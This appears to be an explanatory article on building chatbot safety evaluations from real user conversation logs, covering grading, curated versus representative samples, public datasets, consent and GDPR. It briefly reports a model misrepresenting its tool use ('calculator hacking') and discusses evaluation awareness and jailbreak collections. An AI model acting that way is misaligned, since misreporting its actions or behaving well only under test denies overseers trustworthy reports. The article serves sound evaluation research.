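# Building AI safety evaluations from real user conversations: consent, drift and contamination

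## What a safety evaluation built from user logs is

A safety evaluation of a chatbot tests whether the model behind it produces output that its developer's rules forbid, such as abuse aimed at a person or help with a crime. Developers run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. Evaluators can write the test messages by hand, generate them with another model, or take them from conversation logs, the stored records of chats between real people and a deployed system. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* introduced a public dataset of one million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses and built a safety benchmark from it. By 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was reporting log-based results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models.

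### Prompts, model, grader and score

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as giving an AI an input and applying grading logic to its output. A safety test therefore has four parts. The prompts are messages, often preceded by some earlier conversation. The model answers each prompt. The grader, a person or another model, uses a written rule to decide whether each answer is a failure. The score summarizes these decisions, usually as the percentage of answers that failed or passed.

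Grading is the hard part because an acceptable free-text answer can take many forms. Simple code can check whether a program runs, but it handles free text badly. Human reviewers set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluators of chat therefore use a language model with a written rubric, which Anthropic says needs calibration against human graders. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, also advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The grading rule must also be clear. Anthropic considers a test item good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

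Models also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so evaluators repeat each item. In Anthropic's example, a system that succeeds 75% of the time on a single trial succeeds in all three of three trials only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Repetition is important for testing jailbreaks, adversarial prompts that try to switch off a model's refusals, because an attacker can try again. In one jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them.

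### What one log record contains

A hypothetical company runs a general-purpose chatbot and holds one million conversations whose users agreed to research use. One record might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Conversation number | 481207 |
| Time of last message | 14 March 2026, 09:12 |
| Model version | The operator's current model |
| Country and language | Ireland, English |
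| Permission | Research use: yes |
| User messages | Two: a request to rewrite a letter to a landlord about an unreturned deposit, then a request to make the letter frightening |
| Model replies | Two drafts of the letter |

The record has no field showing whether the second draft broke the operator's rule against harassment. A grader has to add that label, and reasonable people could disagree about it. The draft also came from the old model, but the operator wants to evaluate a new one. The operator therefore cuts the record after the second user message, discarding the final reply. The remaining messages form a prefix, which the new model can answer as if the user had just sent the last message.

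### Two evaluations from the same million conversations

The operator is about to replace its model and wants to build two evaluations.

To build a curated adversarial set, a developer searches its logs for adversarial prompts and for conversations in which the current model misbehaved, and keeps perhaps 1,000 of the hardest. This set tests whether a model resists each attack. To build a representative sample, the developer draws perhaps 100,000 conversations at random, most of them harmless, and has the new model answer each prefix. The developer uses the answers to estimate how often the new model will fail in use. Deployment simulation, a method of forecasting a model's behaviour before release, uses this kind of sample.

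The same model can get very different scores on a curated test set and in production traffic, the conversations users have with it after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) published both OpenAI's curated-set results for its model GPT-5.4 and the failure rates they measured in the model's production traffic.

| Category | Failures on curated prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in production |
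|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Harassment failures were about 330 times as frequent on the curated prompts as in production. The order of the categories also changed, so a constant factor can't correct for the difference. Sexual content failures were less than a third as frequent as harassment failures on the curated prompts, but more frequent in production. For non-violent wrongdoing, the curated prompts produced no failures, while about one reply in 8,800 failed in production.

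A model's overall failure rate is the sum of w × f over all kinds of conversation, where w is the share of traffic that a kind makes up and f is the chance that the model fails in it. Suppose 0.3% of the operator's conversations invite harassment and the new model fails in 20% of those. These failures then occur in 0.003 × 0.20 of all conversations, or 60 per 100,000. A curated set of prompts can't be used to estimate w, and it doesn't give a representative value of f either, because the operator picked the prompts for being hard.

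Picking prompts that defeated earlier models also biases comparisons between models. On a fixed set of jailbreaks in the GPT-6 Astra card, two older models refused less often than Astra. OpenAI says this is expected because attacker models had produced the prompts specifically to break earlier models. Similarly, when an operator fills a set with its current model's failures, the selection gives that model a poor score and accounts for some of its successor's apparent improvement.

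OpenAI's recent publications separate results on "challenging" prompts from results on "representative" ones. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a heading for each. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the challenging set do not represent average traffic. It then uses randomly sampled conversations to forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy.

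Whether a failure's frequency in ordinary use matters more than whether someone can provoke it depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi cares little that someone can jailbreak a model into hateful statements, as long as hateful output is rare in practice. That seems right for harms that accumulate over many replies, but not for harms where a single success could be a catastrophe, because random samples mostly miss rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the lowest rate its experiments could measure was about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, an operator with a random sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of finding even one case. To find failures that rare, the operator has to test the model with prompts chosen to provoke them.

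Neither evaluation has much official guidance yet. NAAIMES focuses on capability tests and leaves out both adversarial testing of safeguards and "propensity evaluations", its term for tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

### How grading errors affect each one

Prevalence is the share of replies that are failures. A grader's false positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it marks as failures, and its false negative rate is the share of failures that it marks as acceptable.

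Suppose the operator's grader has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 10%. The random sample of 100,000 replies contains 60 real failures, and the grader catches 54 of them. It also wrongly marks about 100 of the 99,940 acceptable replies as failures. The operator therefore counts about 154 failures, more than two and a half times the true number, and only about a third of them are real.

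The same grader does well on the curated set. If 200 of 1,000 replies are failures, it catches 180 and wrongly marks about one of the other 800, for a measured rate of 18.1% against a true 20%. When failures are rare, false positives can outnumber them even if the false positive rate is tiny, so a grader that does well on hard prompts may still be unfit for estimating rates.

### Why use logs at all

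Hand-written prompts are easier to obtain than user logs and raise no privacy concerns, but an evaluator who writes them has to think of a failure before testing for it. One argument for logs is that they can reveal failures nobody anticipated. GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which it used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of the model's answers to ordinary logged conversations would have exposed the habit before release. They checked this in retrospect, on one fairly common behaviour, and describe the evidence as limited.

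Logs are also closer to real use. NAAIMES advises evaluators to match test conditions to the conditions of use as far as is practical, and real conversations are often duller than those an evaluator would invent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined a random subset of WildChat, a public collection of chats. They found that about 67% of conversations had two user turns or fewer, and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. Real use can also supply material for curated test sets. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and turning failures that users report into test cases. After pausing the internal deployment of a model meant for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into adversarial evaluations, and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in production.

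The remaining argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, such awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour. A model that behaves well only under examination would get a misleadingly good score. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into evaluations and real traffic. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of production conversations. (That 5.38% is a false positive rate; many of the mistakes involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.)

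The gap probably overstates the advantage for an ordinary chatbot. The conventional tests in the comparison were mathematics and science questions, coding tasks and elaborate scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. GPT-5.2 recognised them largely by their format, such as an exam-style question. An evaluator's plain message about a landlord might be much harder to recognise as a test.

### What logs cost

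A safety test cannot be built from user logs without permission and privacy protections. In the landlord record, the user agreed to research use, but the landlord did not, and the letter may well contain the landlord's name and address. Requiring permission also limits which conversations the results describe. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their production rates best describe that filtered set. The operator's million conversations have the same limitation. If people who refuse research use bring more sensitive problems to the chatbot, a random sample of the consenting users will not show how the model treats those who refuse. Companies usually cannot share private conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll note, so outsiders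 have little opportunity to check the results.

Drift is the change over time in what users and attackers send. People ask a chatbot for different things once it can search the web or edit their files, so older logs may not reflect current requests. The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a weekly-updated collection of publicly shared chats, estimate that public chat datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months. A chatbot's operator has more recent conversations, but any sample it takes also becomes outdated.

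Contamination occurs when test material, or something close to it, reaches a model, so that the score no longer measures what its publisher claims. NAAIMES notes that systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or merely on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen data, and suggests keeping questions or answers private. Keeping a log-based test private is only part of the remedy, because chat logs are also useful training data. An operator that trains its next model on the test conversations will contaminate its own evaluation even if it never publishes them, so it has to set them aside before training begins.

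## Choosing where the conversations come from

The operator in the running example has a million conversations, but it may also want attacks that its users have never tried. Researchers outside the company cannot see its logs. Besides private production logs, evaluators draw on free chat services that record their users, model-comparison sites, publicly shared chat links, and the forums and websites where people trade jailbreaks. Each source attracts different people who want different things from a model, so the same model can get different test results depending on the source.

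### How the main collections came about

Production logs are the most direct record of how people use a model. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT. They put two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demonstrations. Anyone who agreed to the publication of their chats could use the bots without an account. The team grouped 2,713,695 recorded turns (a turn is a user message with the model's reply) into 1,054,528 conversations and reserved 14,743 of them for a separate benchmark. That leaves 1,039,785, one of two totals given in the paper. The other is 1,009,245, and the paper does not explain the difference.

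Ai2, the research institute that publishes WildChat, still lists April 2024 as the end of the collection on the project's website, but the latest release, WildChat-4.8M, includes later conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used conversations from that release up to 31 July 2025.

The conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* come from a free website that let visitors chat with one model, compare two they chose, or compare two anonymous models in a contest called Chatbot Arena. Regularly updated leaderboards gave people a reason to return. A smaller Arena collection has 33,000 conversations with 20 models and, unlike the larger one, includes users' votes on which reply was better.

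Several chatbots let users publish a conversation at a public web address. ShareGPT, a website for sharing ChatGPT conversations, supplied an early dataset of this kind. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) searched web archives for the addresses that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude give to shared chats, then retrieved the pages. In *sharetrawl*, 31% of the addresses came from ShareChat's list, and the rest were found through archives, code repositories, social networks and forums.

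*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes JailbreakHub, a collection of 15,140 prompts, 1,405 of them classed as jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. One of the websites, JailbreakChat, listed only jailbreaks and let visitors vote on how well they worked. It supplied 79 prompts and stopped updating after May 2023.

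| Collection | Size | Dates | Languages | Models | Turns per conversation | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT logs studied by Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million conversations | Aug 2025 – Mar 2026 | – | GPT-5 series | – | – |
| WildChat, 2024 release | 1,039,785 conversations | Apr 2023 – Apr 2024 | 68 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 2.5 | 6.05% of user turns |
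| WildChat-4.8M, public version | 3,199,860 conversations | Apr 2023 – Jul 2025 | 76 | Mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6 | Toxic conversations removed |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | 1,000,000 conversations | Apr – Aug 2023 | 65 or 154 | 25 models, mainly Vicuna | 2.0 | 3.08% of user turns |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 conversations | – | 41 | ChatGPT | 3.5 | 0.16% of user turns |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | Apr 2023 – Oct 2025 | 95 | Five platforms | 4.6 | 2.9% of user turns |
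| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 conversations | 2022 – Sep 2026 | – | Nine platforms | – | 6.15% of conversations |
| JailbreakHub | 15,140 prompts | Dec 2022 – Dec 2023 | – | None: prompts only | – | 9.3% classed as jailbreaks |

The number of languages found in a dataset depends on the counting method. The LMSYS team found 154 in its own data. Zhao and colleagues found 65 in the same data, using a different detection program and leaving out languages with 100 prompts or fewer. A dataset with many languages can still be mostly English. Zhao and colleagues found that English makes up 92% of turns in ShareGPT, 78% in the LMSYS data and 53% in WildChat.

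### Comparing the flagged shares

Only four of the flagged shares in the table are comparable. Each is the share of user turns flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that marks messages as sexual, violent, hateful, harassing or related to self-harm. WildChat's share is about twice that of LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareChat, and nearly forty times that of ShareGPT.

The middle two cannot be ranked. Zhao and colleagues scored only 1,000 examples from the LMSYS data. If each example was a conversation, they contained about 2,000 user turns, and with sampling error alone the true share could be between about 2.3% and 3.8%. OpenAI has also revised its tool since 2023, so the later scoring of ShareChat may have used a different version. Neither problem much affects the gap between WildChat and ShareGPT, because the same team scored both.

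The 6.15% for *sharetrawl* is the share of whole conversations that a Claude model scored at 50 or more on a 100-point scale of harm, so it does not measure the same thing as WildChat's 6.05%. A long conversation has more chances to include a flagged message than a single turn does. In ShareChat, for example, OpenAI's tool flags 2.9% of user turns, but 6.8% of conversations have at least one flagged user turn and 9.4% have a flagged message from either side.

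The choice of classifier can affect the flagged share as much as the choice of unit. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* also ran four classifiers on individual turns, though not all on the same ones, and the flagged shares ranged from 1.69% to 4.80%. The kinds of harm flagged also differ between datasets. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of WildChat's flagged user turns, while about 84% of the flagged conversations in *sharetrawl* carry a misinformation label. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, so WildChat may contain a good deal of uncounted misinformation.

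These differences change the forecast failure rate. The operator's earlier forecast of 60 harassment failures per 100,000 came from 0.003 × 0.20, where 0.003 is the share of conversations that invite harassment. Suppose the operator had no logs and took that share from a public dataset instead. Zhao and colleagues report harassment flags for 0.70% of WildChat and 0.06% of ShareGPT. If the operator treated each flag as a conversation that invites harassment, its forecast for the same model would be 140 failures per 100,000 using WildChat (0.0070 × 0.20) and 12 using ShareGPT (0.0006 × 0.20).

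### Who is missing and who is over-represented

Operators exclude some conversations from the production logs they study. Besides the groups mentioned earlier, Williams and colleagues left out OpenAI's employees, traffic from its coding agent Codex, and requests that other companies' software sends directly to the model. The rates they measured may therefore not hold for a medical or legal product that another developer builds on the same model. An operator can at least count the conversations it excluded and see which products they came from, but nobody can do that for people who never visited WildChat.

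Zhao and colleagues suspect that WildChat's anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Anonymity plausibly contributed to the high flagged share, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the LMSYS website required no registration either and its share was about half as large. Zhao's team also warns that members of the Reddit forums where links to WildChat circulated may be over-represented. Yan and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that people who know researchers are recording them may behave more respectably than usual. WildChat's users knew they were being recorded, and their messages still have the highest flagged share of the four comparable collections.

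Both Ai2 and the original paper warn that technical users are overrepresented, since developers are the main visitors to Hugging Face. The conversation topics only partly support this. When Zhao and colleagues classified 1,000 conversations, writing help made up 61.9% of the English ones and coding only 6.7%. The technical slant is clearer in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, where coding and software were the most common subjects and the team says most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models.

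The best check on WildChat is a comparison with private logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares it with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, grouping users by the number of days they were active. Even among the least active users, WildChat had a very different mix of subjects than Bing Copilot.

| Subject | Share for least active Copilot users | Share for least active WildChat users |
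|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Hicke and Tomlinson then measured how much the two services' overall mixes differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. In subject mix, WildChat was 0.28 from the least active Copilot users and 0.19 from the most active. They conclude that WildChat over-represents "power users". Part of the gap must come from the products, though. Copilot was attached to a search engine, and simple factual questions made up 62% of its tasks at the start of the study. A general chatbot like the operator's may well fall between the two.

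Power users are also not necessarily skilled users. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a model judge how well people in 27,000 WildChat conversations directed the AI, for instance by refining their requests and questioning its answers. Very few people scored high, and the share in the lowest group grew over time. WildChat users may bring the same tasks as heavy users but lack their technique. Correcting for any of this is difficult because, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes, the users are anonymous and their demographic makeup is unknown. An evaluator cannot give more weight to older people or to nurses without knowing which conversations are theirs.

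On a model-comparison site, the share of harmful requests can also depend heavily on which model's conversations an evaluator picks. Nearly half of the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* were with Vicuna-13B, the default, and only 0.7% were with GPT-4. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a user message in 3.2% of the conversations with Vicuna-13B, but in 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. The team kept duplicates, so a few persistent people or scripts could be behind the higher rate.

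A shared conversation reaches a dataset only if somebody publishes it and a researcher finds the link. According to *sharetrawl*, people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", while Yan and colleagues expect them to hold back whatever seems inappropriate. Both could be right, since a person might keep a sexual conversation private but publish one in which the chatbot invented a scandal about a politician. That would fit the low proportion of flagged content in ShareChat and the many misinformation labels in *sharetrawl*. Biswas and Lin found another sign of selection. After a model made a checkable claim, ShareChat users asked for evidence or disputed the claim in 30.3% of their next messages, compared with 25.2% in WildChat. The two datasets cover different models, so sharing habits may explain only part of that difference.

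The way a dataset's builders search for shared links also affects its mix of platforms. ChatGPT supplies 72% of the conversations in ShareChat and 47% of those in *sharetrawl*, while Grok supplies 10% and 33%. The *sharetrawl* maintainers say their mix reflects which links can be found, not how much people use each platform. The mix changes any overall rate of flagged conversations, because their grader flagged 10.4% of Grok conversations and 4.1% of ChatGPT conversations.

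Jailbreak forums are the furthest from ordinary use. Shen and colleagues identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels posters had attached. From the largest Reddit forum, they took only posts labelled as jailbreaks or as ways around the rules, which left 176 prompts from more than 163,000 posts. From FlowGPT, a general prompt-sharing site, they took 8,754 prompts, 405 of which users had tagged as jailbreaks. The share of JailbreakHub prompts that are jailbreaks, 9.3%, reflects these choices and doesn't measure how often people attack chatbots.

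A forum post may also have failed when its author tried it, or nobody may ever have sent it to a model. Only 803 accounts posted jailbreaks, and 79% of those did so only once. Popular posts do reach real systems, however. Zhao and colleagues traced seven well-known jailbreaks in WildChat, often as exact copies of the online versions, and counted 9,845 uses. Only 211 users accounted for the 3,903 uses of one jailbreak. A list of forum posts would count that prompt once, the same as a prompt nobody used.

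### Repeated and automated conversations

Large public collections contain fewer distinct conversations than their totals suggest. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with the 3,199,860 conversations in the public WildChat-4.8M. Removing exact duplicates left 2,869,082, of which 758,979 were already in the 2024 release. Of the remainder, 1,016,665 were in English, and a filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences cut these to 247,830.

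Much of the repetition has identifiable causes. Potts and Sudhof estimate that more than 200,000 conversations came from one automated agent that someone was apparently running in an online group chat. They also found 4,335 conversations built on a single viral template for writing image-generator prompts, all from before October 2024. These made up about a quarter of the English conversations they had sampled from that period. Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main analysis at September 2024 because the later data contained large bursts of templated requests for tasks such as translation. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) filtered out every conversation that named characters from one video game because a single prolific user's stories about them were so common.

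Repetition can distort a failure rate even in a random sample. The automated agent accounts for about 6% of the public WildChat-4.8M. If the operator had a similar client, about 6,250 of its 100,000 sampled conversations would come from that client. At the rate of 60 per 100,000, the other 93,750 would produce about 56 failures. If the new model failed in 1% of the client's conversations, that client alone would add about 63 more, roughly doubling the measured rate.

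Deleting the client's conversations may not be right, because they are real traffic that the new model will also have to answer. Potts and Sudhof left both unusual groups out of their main analysis but note that a product developer would want to study them. It is sensible for the operator to keep such conversations in the sample and report the rate with and without them. The operator can separate them using its account records, which is easier than in WildChat, where users are identified only by scrambled internet addresses.

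Another problem with using WildChat-4.8M to measure safety is that its publisher removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total, from the public version. These include many of the conversations most likely to provoke a failure, so a failure rate estimated from the rest would probably be too low. The 2024 release described by Zhao and colleagues still has its toxic turns, so it is better for measuring safety despite its age.

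### Which source suits which evaluation

The operator should draw its representative sample from its own logs. They contain its users' requests, in the languages they use, with replies from its current model. No public collection matches the logs on all three, and adding public conversations would only make the sample less like the operator's traffic.

An outside researcher who needs such a sample has to use a substitute, and the 2024 release of WildChat is probably the best available for ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll drew their random subset from it and found it a loose but useful stand-in for production traffic, though a poor one for tasks in which a model uses tools. WildChat also has a practical advantage over *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. A prefix from a longer conversation includes the old model's earlier replies, and in the LMSYS data many of those come from Vicuna, a much weaker model than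 those tested today. About 59% of WildChat conversations have only one turn, so their prefixes contain no old replies. Shared links and forum posts are unsuitable for estimating rates because people chose them for being unusual.

The curated adversarial set can draw on almost any source. The operator's own logs should come first because they show which attacks people direct at its product, but they may not offer much variety. If the seven well-known jailbreaks were as common in the operator's million conversations as in WildChat, the operator would find about 9,500 uses of them but only seven distinct prompts. JailbreakHub has 1,405 prompts, including many that the operator's users may not have discovered yet. Before using them, the operator has to check that they work on a current model and, for universal jailbreaks, supply the payload.

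Model-comparison logs are useful for attacks that have been tried on several models. The LMSYS team built its safety benchmark from the five top jailbreak attempts against each of ten models. These 50 conversations separated the models well, with attack success rates from 16% against Llama-2-13B-chat to 74% against Alpaca-13B. Shared links can supply failures that a search for jailbreaks would miss, such as the 4,057 conversations in *sharetrawl* that its grader labelled as defamation. If the operator fills its 1,000 places from all of these sources, it should record each prompt's source and report scores separately for each, so that a model's good results on old forum posts don't hide poor results on prompts from its own users.

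## Getting consent and the legal right to use conversations

The landlord record in the running example has a field that reads "Research use: yes". The scope of that permission depends on what the user saw before giving it. Some people in the main collections accepted a notice about public release, and others never heard that anyone might study their words. Four questions help to compare the forms of permission: whether the user could foresee the use, whether they could refuse and still get the service, whether the permission covers other people named in the chat, and whether the user can withdraw later.

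An evaluator also needs a legal right to hold and process the text, which the user's agreement does not always provide. For example, a tenant who shares a letter involving their landlord can agree to research on it only for themselves.

### What the user saw

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser plug-in that people install to donate their chats to a public dataset. Users accept terms stating that the content will become public. While the plug-in is recording, a banner at the top of the page shows this and has a pause button. Conversations stay on the user's own computer for 24 hours, and the user can read and delete them before the plug-in uploads them. People who refuse lose nothing, because the chatbot works without the plug-in. In a trial with ten people, half reported using the review window to rate or delete conversations.

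Giving users that much control can distort a sample. Suppose the operator gave its users the same 24 hours, and they deleted half of the conversations that invite harassment but only 2% of the others. The share inviting harassment would fall from 0.3% to about 0.15%, and the forecast would fall from 60 failures per 100,000 to about 31, even though the model hadn't changed.

Before using WildChat's chatbot, visitors had to accept an agreement that explained what data the team would collect and how the team might use and share it. They then had to accept a second confirmation message. Anyone who declined could still use ChatGPT, but at the time OpenAI charged a subscription for GPT-4, which WildChat offered for free.

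The LMSYS team treated acceptance of its website's terms of use as consent to release conversations. The terms stated that the service collected users' dialogue and might distribute it under an open licence. The site's successor, Arena, still works this way. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Arena may publish users' inputs and the models' outputs, including personal information, and it warns people not to submit anything they would not want made public. Arena's *FAQ* says that conversations go into public research datasets and to model developers after de-identification. It also says that Arena does not release full conversation logs, so a user could reasonably be unsure how much of a chat might be published.

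According to LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2025), issued under the company's earlier brand, users accept the terms merely by browsing the website. The terms forbid sexual, violent and harassing content, so users broke the rules in many of the conversations that safety evaluators most want. The licence users grant covers everything they submit, so the company can presumably use those conversations anyway. The terms also ban personal information, but evaluators should not assume that users obey that ban either.

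Ordinary commercial chatbots have a switch on a settings page that controls whether users' conversations are used for training. OpenAI's is labelled "Improve the model for everyone" and is on by default for personal accounts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers. All six feed users' inputs back into their models, according to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The article also reports that in September 2025 Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations with its chatbot Claude unless they opt out. Anthropic also reserved the right to use conversations flagged for safety review, even from people who had opted out. Flagged conversations are the most likely to contain adversarial prompts, so a developer with a similar rule could build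 a curated adversarial set partly from users who opted out of training.

Users can easily refuse a default setting, but they can also easily miss it. Those who notice the words "improve the model" will probably think of training rather than testing. Testing is milder in one respect, since it does not put the user's words into a model that strangers will query. However, a human grader may read the conversation, which someone picturing an automated process would not expect.

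People who share a chat by link see a notice that anyone with the link can open it. People who post a jailbreak on a forum usually see no notice about research use, though they can expect strangers to read the prompt and try it.

| Form of permission | Was the use foreseeable? | Could the user refuse and still be served? | Other people in the chat | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLM plug-in | Yes | Yes | Terms ask users to leave out identifying details | Free for 24 hours, then by request |
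| WildChat agreement | Yes, after two notices | Not on that site | No say | Hard to prove authorship without an account |
| LMSYS and Arena terms | For those who read the terms | Not on that site | Users promise to have their permission | Licence is irrevocable under the 2025 terms |
| Model-improvement setting | Training yes, testing less clearly | Yes | No say | Stops later use |
| Share link | Reading yes, collection doubtful | Yes, sharing is optional | No say | Deleting the link leaves copies |
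| Forum post | Reuse of the prompt yes, research doubtful | Nobody asks | Rarely relevant to a jailbreak | Deleting the post leaves copies |

None of the six gives third parties a real choice. LMArena makes the most explicit attempt, with terms that bar users from posting content about an identifiable person without that person's permission. But a tenant who wants a letter to frighten the landlord won't ask the landlord's permission first. The clause may protect the company in a dispute, but the landlord still doesn't know that the record exists. In practice, protecting the landlord requires removing the name and address and limiting who can read the record.

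### Which production logs qualify

Williams and colleagues show how a developer can turn account settings into a rule for admitting conversations. Their main experiments followed this rule.

| Traffic | Main experiments |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users who allow model improvement | Admitted, subject to the exclusions below |
| ChatGPT users who do not allow it | Excluded |
| Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history and out of training | Excluded |
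| OpenAI employees | Excluded |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, sold to organisations | Excluded |
| API traffic, sent by other companies' software | Excluded |
| The coding agent Codex | Excluded |
| Conversations with file attachments | Excluded because OpenAI's processing system could not handle them |

Automated processing removed account identifiers and identifying information before the team used any of the admitted conversations, and the paper reports only aggregate results.

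Permission alone is a good reason to leave out Enterprise and API traffic. OpenAI's contract is with an organisation, such as a bank or clinic, but the person typing may be an employee or a patient. The developer can infer little about what that person would accept from a setting the organisation chose.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees to test whether they could simulate coding work realistically. They needed the state of the code at the time of each session, which a company has for its own projects. Such records probably reveal less about strangers' private lives than consumer chats do. But employees can't easily refuse an employer, and European regulators doubt that consent at work is usually freely given. The operator should not rely on a general employment policy to justify copying its staff's conversations into an evaluation.

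Rules about which conversations are eligible also affect the estimated failure rate. Suppose a fifth of the operator's traffic comes from people who refused research use, and 0.6% of their conversations invite harassment, compared with 0.3% among people who agreed. If the new model fails in 20% of such conversations in both groups, it fails in 120 of every 100,000 conversations with people who refused and 60 of every 100,000 with people who agreed. The overall rate is 72 per 100,000, but an estimate based only on people who agreed would be 60. The operator cannot measure the 0.6% without reading conversations it has promised not to use for research. It can, however, count the excluded conversations from account settings, and should publish their share of traffic beside the estimate.

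### Did people who shared a link agree to research?

Yan and colleagues built ShareChat from conversations that users had already shared through public links. They see a scientific advantage in this approach, because people who chat first and share later have no reason to perform for a researcher. They also defend the collection as ethical because users created the links voluntarily, the collectors did not bypass any login, and an institutional ethics board approved the work.

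The argument from voluntary sharing weakened in the summer of 2025, when journalists found shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. ChatGPT had let users tick a box to make a shared chat discoverable, and OpenAI withdrew the option because people could too easily expose something by accident. Google then stopped listing the links, but the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, had its own record of them. In *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to*, a blogger at julian-b.xyz reported in 2025 having retrieved 143,142 shared links from that record, covering ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and three other services. Some of the chats contained access keys for computer systems, and those from Claude gave the full name of the person who created the link.

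The blogger accepts that the companies told users the links were public, but thinks most of those users did not expect anyone to be able to find them. This is only one person's opinion. The access keys are somewhat better evidence, since few people would knowingly publish a working key, although programmers also leave keys by mistake in code they mean to publish.

Yan's team found its links mainly through the same archive. The team's scientific argument is also in tension with its ethical one. If users didn't change their behaviour in shared chats as people do when they know they are being watched, that is because they weren't thinking about researchers. A link is good evidence that a user accepted some readers, but not that they accepted a permanent research copy.

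Where a link was found is some evidence of what its author wanted, since a person who posts a chat on Reddit is seeking an audience and a person who sends the link to a colleague is not. *sharetrawl* records the particular post or archive snapshot where the link was found for 154,392 of the 243,997 conversations its maintainers scored for harm. An evaluator could therefore keep only links that appeared in a public post, but the collection would be smaller and even less typical. Some posts will have come from someone other than the chat's author, so the check is useful but not conclusive.

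### What European data protection law requires

The landlord record came from Ireland. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers services to people in the Union, so it covers this record even if the operator is American. The GDPR protects information about any identifiable person, so it covers the landlord as well as the tenant. A de-identified record falls outside the regulation only if nobody could reasonably work out who the people in it are.

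In Europe, a developer needs one of six legal grounds to use user conversations, of which only consent and legitimate interests are realistic. Consent must be free, specific, informed and given by a clear action, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the website Planet49, that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. A model-improvement switch that is on by default has the same defect, so a developer that relies on one needs to use legitimate interests instead. The developer must then have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's own interests do not outweigh it. People can object to the use.

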